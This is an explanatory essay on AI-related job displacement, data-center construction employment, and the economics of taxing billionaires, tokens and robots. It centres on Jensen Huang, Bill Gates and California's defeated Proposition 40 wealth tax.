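For now, the gains in construction are about as large as the measured losses elsewhere. In June 2026, Goldman estimated that data centers were adding roughly 9,000 construction jobs a month, while AI was removing about 11,000 in the industries it affected most. If Goldman is also right that AI will displace 15 million people over ten years, construction could absorb only a small share of them. The American Edge Project, a technology-industry advocacy group, expects the boom to create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs and 697,000 permanent ones, according to Lichtenberg. That would be fewer than five permanent jobs for every 100 displaced workers.

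Many of the jobs are also far from the people who might need them. Only half of American metropolitan areas gained construction jobs in the year to autumn 2026, with Houston gaining the most and Atlanta losing the most, according to the Associated General Contractors of America's *One-Half of Metro Areas Add Construction Jobs Over the Past 12 Months* (2026). An Atlanta paralegal with children in school might have to live away from home for months at a time to work on a data center.

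Training is another obstacle, because American electricians usually spend four or five years as apprentices. Someone who started in January 2027 would qualify in 2031 or 2032, about when the work at Piketon is due to end. But apprentices earn wages and work on real projects from the beginning. They can also use the same skills later in houses, hospitals and power stations, so the trade is more secure than any one job in it. Construction laborers need much less training, but they earn less.

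Some young office workers have already moved into the trades. Infobae describes Kwaku Afriyie, a 23-year-old with a cybersecurity degree who left an entry-level computing job for fear of losing it to AI. Afriyie is now an apprentice electrician near Washington and earns about $30 an hour, or just over $60,000 a year. That is about what a typical American paralegal earns and well above the pay of most call-center workers.

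A 50-year-old would have fewer working years to recover the cost of starting again, and might not be able to do the physical work. Most paralegals are women, but only about 3 percent of electricians are, so few people have made this move before. In Goldman Sachs' *How Will AI Affect the US Labor Market?* (2026), the analyst Evan Tylenda says displaced knowledge workers may be poorly suited to the skilled technical jobs employers most need to fill.

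The AI industry also creates office jobs. The most numerous are for data labelers, who check and classify the material that AI models learn from. Infobae cites LinkedIn estimates of about 280,000 new data labeling jobs between 2024 and 2026. Many data labelers used to be editors or data analysts. Their median pay is $51,000, the lowest of the AI occupations LinkedIn listed.

### What could end the boom

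Construction jobs last only as long as companies keep starting new projects. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, expects AI investment's boost to economic growth to peak in late 2026 or early 2027, according to IBTimes UK. Construction workers could keep their jobs after that peak. If data centers employed 200,000 builders one year and 300,000 in each of the next two, the boom would add no jobs in the third year, but nobody would be laid off. Analysts still expected the largest technology companies to increase their investment by 22 to 45 percent in 2027.

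Shares in AI and chip companies fell sharply in October and November 2026, partly because investors were worried about how companies would pay for this construction. Any effect on jobs would come later, when companies tried to finance new projects, because lower share prices don't stop projects that are already funded. Companies now depend much more on borrowing. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle issued $121 billion of bonds in 2025, compared with an average of $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, according to Infobae.

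Nvidia's guarantee makes Piketon easier to finance, but it also makes the project more dependent on the AI industry. If demand for AI collapsed, OpenAI might be unable to pay its rent while Nvidia was selling fewer chips. Axios notes fears of a "circular" bubble, in which AI companies support one another's spending.

Local residents blocked or delayed nearly $200 billion worth of data centers in the first half of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures cited by BGR. In Texas, Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has called for a statewide moratorium. In March, days before officials announced the Piketon project, rural Ohioans filed a petition for a constitutional ban on very large data centers, according to WTOP's *Trump officials announce 10-gigawatt data center, gas plants* (2026). Steffen's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* (2026) cites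 a poll in which 75 percent of likely Ohio voters said they would oppose a data center nearby. The threat of a ban can briefly increase hiring, because developers rush to finish before it takes effect.

Piketon could also run short of power. It can use mostly existing power lines for its first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the total, but the rest depends on new power plants and transmission lines. OpenAI says the project still needs permits, environmental reviews and financing, so most of the 35,000 construction jobs are not yet certain.

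If Gates is right, robots will begin competing for some construction work by 2030, before an apprentice who starts in 2027 would qualify. Robots will probably take over repetitive tasks, such as moving materials, before they can rewire old buildings, because each rewiring job is different. New data centers may be easier, because builders install the same equipment in the same way thousands of times.

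## Taxing the very rich instead of the machines

Most people who lose office jobs to AI will not move into construction, and Huang hasn't said who should pay to support them. But for most of 2026 he said he was willing to pay a wealth tax on California's billionaires that would have cost him about $8 billion.

### What Huang was willing to pay

A union of California health care workers proposed the tax to make up for federal cuts to health care funding. The California Secretary of State's *Imposes One-Time Tax on Certain Taxpayers*, the official voter guide to the measure, sets out the terms. Anyone worth more than $1 billion who lived in the state on 1 January 2026 would owe a one-time tax of 5 percent of their net worth, excluding most real estate, pensions and retirement accounts. The tax would be due in 2027, but people could spread it over five years for an extra charge. Health care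 would get 90 percent of the money and the rest would go to education, food assistance and administration, with none of it meant for workers displaced by AI.

Huang said in January that he was "perfectly fine" with the tax. At Stanford in April, he urged other billionaires to move to California and not to leave. Munis put Huang's fortune at about $167 billion at the time, so 5 percent would have been $8.35 billion, or $1.67 billion a year for five years before the extra charge.

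Huang's actual tax bill would have depended on Nvidia's share price, because the state planned to value fortunes on 31 December 2026, according to The San Francisco Standard's *If you’re reading this and you’re a California billionaire, hide your wallet* (2025). The table uses estimates from Accounting Today's *Nvidia CEO 'perfectly fine' with billionaires tax* for January, Munis for April, El Cronista's *Jensen Huang, CEO de Nvidia* for September, and Fore's *As Jensen Huang watches his $136 billion wealth tumble* (2026) for November.

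| Month in 2026 | Huang's estimated fortune | 5 percent tax |
|---|---|---|
| January | $155.8 billion | $7.8 billion |
| April | $167 billion | $8.4 billion |
| September | $182 billion | $9.1 billion |
| November | $136 billion | $6.8 billion |

Little of this wealth reaches Huang as income. Nvidia paid him $35.5 million in its 2026 fiscal year, mostly in shares, so a single installment of $1.67 billion would have equaled about 47 years of that pay. He would have had to sell shares or borrow against them to cover it. Palmer Luckey, who also opposed Cuban's token tax, complained that the measure would force founders to sell large parts of their companies.

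Huang was willing to pay the tax but did not campaign for it. "I prefer lower taxes. However, I also don't mind paying taxes," he said at the Milken Institute in May. Burleigh (2026) reports in *As billionaires fight a tax hike, Jensen Huang says paying $8 billion* that Huang told CBS that being able to pay $8 billion over five years was "a privilege", and that he credited his success to the opportunities America gave him.

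He has not presented a wealth tax as a remedy for job losses. At the Stanford event, he called the claim that AI is destroying jobs "just false", so he would have little reason to propose a tax to address such losses.

### Defeat in November

Voters rejected the tax, Proposition 40, by 52.8 to 47.2 percent on 3 November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Wealthy opponents gave $378 million to defeat it, including $102 million from Google co-founder Sergey Brin, while the campaign for it raised $33.5 million. Governor Newsom and several large unions and health care groups also opposed it. In a poll just before the election, 45 percent of voters favored taxing billionaires more to fund public services, while 35 percent prioritized keeping billionaires in the state.

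Voters also narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans retroactive taxes and new state taxes on financial assets. Only another statewide vote can undo it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. The union has talked of trying again in 2028.

Huang will therefore not owe the $8 billion. He also no longer speaks for Nvidia, which announced that he resigned as chief executive and left the board on 12 November.

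Taxes on high incomes did better with voters. Washington's voters kept a 9.9 percent tax on household income above $1 million, and Colorado's approved higher rates for high earners. But income taxes collect little from people whose wealth is mostly in shares they haven't sold. At Washington's rate, someone with Huang's pay would owe about $3.4 million a year, or about 0.2 percent of $1.67 billion.

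### How much California would have gained

Supporters expected the tax to raise $100 billion, which is 5 percent of the $2 trillion that California's billionaires were thought to own. The state's Legislative Analyst predicted only "tens of billions". In March, researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution estimated about $40 billion, according to Reason (2026). CBS News later cited a Stanford study's estimate of about $30 billion.

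Departures explain part of the difference. The study cited by CBS News found that billionaires who had already left, including Brin and Google's other founder, Larry Page, had taken $540 billion with them, or 30 percent of the total. That would leave about $1.26 trillion, 5 percent of which is $63 billion. The study's $30 billion figure must also allow for other losses, such as tax avoidance.

Yet Bove (2026) reports in *Even if every California billionaire left tomorrow, it would take 25 years* that only six prominent billionaires announced that they had moved before the January deadline, and that the number living in California rose from 239 in January to 253 in May. Both sides could be right, because California can gain a dozen less wealthy billionaires and still lose much of its taxable wealth if Brin and Page leave.

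The larger dispute was over the income tax that departing billionaires would no longer pay. The Hoover Institution's *CA Decides* argues that losing that revenue would turn the gain into a net loss of $25 billion. Bove cites a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which found that the state's billionaires paid $4.1 billion in state income tax in 2025. The lost income tax would take about ten years to cancel out a $40 billion gain if they all left, and about 40 years if a quarter of the tax base left.

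A permanent loss would eventually exceed any one-time gain, so the answer depends partly on how far ahead one looks. The Legislative Analyst expected the state to lose less than $1 billion a year in income tax. The loss could be larger if departing founders took their companies and employees with them, or started their next companies elsewhere.

Acemoglu supported the measure, even though his own research concerns taxes on automation. He and other economists pointed out that venture investment in California had risen since the union proposed the tax. The increase is weak evidence that the tax was harmless, because the AI boom would probably have drawn investors to California anyway.

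### Compared with taxing tokens and robots

A one-time wealth tax does not affect an employer's choice between a person and a machine, because it changes the cost of neither. Suppose replacing workers with machines raises the value of the owner's shares by $10 million. A 5 percent tax would take $500,000 of that, leaving the owner with a gain of $9.5 million.

Gates wants a tax to pay for retraining and a stronger safety net, and to slow the move away from human labor. A wealth tax could therefore achieve the first aim without the second. Displaced workers would get money but no extra time to adjust, though the lack of time matters less if Huang is right about jobs.

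A one-time tax that raised $40 billion could employ about 107,000 people for five years at $75,000 a year each. Casar's 3 percent token tax would take more than 13 years to raise as much from $100 billion of annual AI sales, but it would continue after that. Gates expects permanent job losses, and a one-time tax can't fund permanent support.

An annual wealth tax would solve that problem. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna introduced a federal bill to tax billionaires' wealth at 5 percent every year. If Huang's fortune stayed at $167 billion apart from the tax, he would pay about $38 billion over five years, more than four times his California bill. His remarks about the California tax don't show that he would accept an annual one. An annual tax could also discourage investment, including in machines, but it would not single out machines that replace workers.

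Revenue from a wealth tax is unsteady because so much of the wealth is in shares. Huang's California tax bill would have been a quarter smaller based on his wealth in November than in September. A token tax might hold up better when the stock market falls, because companies that use AI to answer calls or write software would still need it. Over a longer period, a wealth tax could do better if AI replaced many workers and its owners kept most of the gains. Their fortunes would grow as more people needed support, while falling token prices could reduce what a token tax collected for each worker replaced.

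There are also different ways to avoid each tax. A billionaire can avoid a state tax by moving to Nevada. A company can avoid a token tax by running an open-weight model, or a robot tax by buying equipment that falls outside the legal definition of a robot. California's January deadline was meant to stop people from leaving after they saw how the campaign was going, but Proposition 42 now forbids such retroactive taxes. Newsom has said he would prefer a federal tax on billionaires. That would be harder to avoid because American citizens owe federal tax wherever they live, but lawyers disagree about whether the Constitution allows a federal wealth tax.

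Tax officials would also have to decide what everything was worth. Nvidia's shares have a public price, but Meyersohn (2026) explains in *The billionaires telling other billionaires to shut up and pay their taxes* that art and complicated business partnerships are hard to value. The California measure included penalties of 20 to 40 percent of any tax that people knowingly understated. Officials would not need to decide what counts as a robot or why a company had employed fewer people.

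### Gates on taxing billionaires

Gates has supported higher taxes on the rich for much longer than he has worried about AI and jobs. He told the journalist Kevin Perry in 2024 that he would be tens of billions of dollars poorer if he had designed the tax system, and that he was a "huge believer" in the estate tax, which applies to what people leave when they die. But in an online discussion reported by Fortune (2023), he said he wouldn't ban anyone from being worth a billion dollars, because people should still have an incentive to start companies.

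In autumn 2026 Gates linked these taxes to AI, telling the Financial Times that "in a world of AI" tax systems would have to change, including "the ability to tax billionaires" (Pringle, 2026, *Bill Gates believes a billionaire's tax is the only option*). He said governments would always have the main responsibility for inequality, and that philanthropy could not be the safety net because it is voluntary.

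Gates is giving virtually all his wealth, about $100 billion, to his foundation to spend within 20 years. At $75,000 a year per job, that money would employ everyone left jobless by a one-point rise in the American unemployment rate for only about nine months.

Gates and Huang agree that people as rich as they are can pay more tax. Gates wants this in addition to taxes on tokens and robots, and sees it as part of preparing for AI. Huang sees paying tax as a way of giving something back.

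### Public ownership of AI companies

A government could also share the gains from AI by owning part of the companies. Sanders has proposed this in a bill described in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month*, a hostile article in the libertarian magazine Reason. AI companies with at least $200 million in annual receipts would pay a 50 percent tax in new shares. A company with 100 million shares, for example, would issue another 100 million to the Treasury, leaving its existing owners with half the company.

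Sanders estimates that the public's shares would be worth $7 trillion. Each year the fund would pay out 5 percent of their average value, or about $350 billion, which is roughly $1,000 for every American. The $1,000 is a yearly payment, despite the magazine's headline. Payments would depend on AI companies' share prices, although using an average would smooth out some of the changes. The bill itself could also lower those prices, since investors would pay less for companies in which the government held half the shares and chose some of the directors.

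The bill would cover Nvidia, and nearly all of Huang's fortune is in Nvidia shares, so it could cost him about ten times as much as the California tax. Like a wealth tax, it would not directly affect an employer's choice between buying tokens and hiring a person. The public's representatives on AI companies' boards would have to consider workers' welfare, but most businesses that use AI to replace staff would have no such representatives.

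President Trump and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have also raised the idea of public stakes in AI companies. The Associated Press asked Huang about it in June 2026, in an interview that the Los Angeles Times published as *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says society needs ‘new social norms’*. Huang said he was "not exactly sure what they're trying to achieve". He argued that Americans already have a stake in AI companies because the companies pay taxes, create jobs and make money for the many Americans who own shares.

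Shareholding is the weakest part of that argument. The richest 1 percent of Americans own more than half of the stock market, according to Federal Reserve data that Pringle cites, so they get more than half of any gain in share prices. Nvidia pays tax on large profits, but OpenAI and Anthropic are not yet profitable. Huang and Gates disagree about whether the companies create enough jobs. A bookkeeper who owned no shares and lost a $50,000 job to AI would gain nothing from a rise in Nvidia's stock. Under Sanders's bill, the same bookkeeper would get about $1,000 a year.
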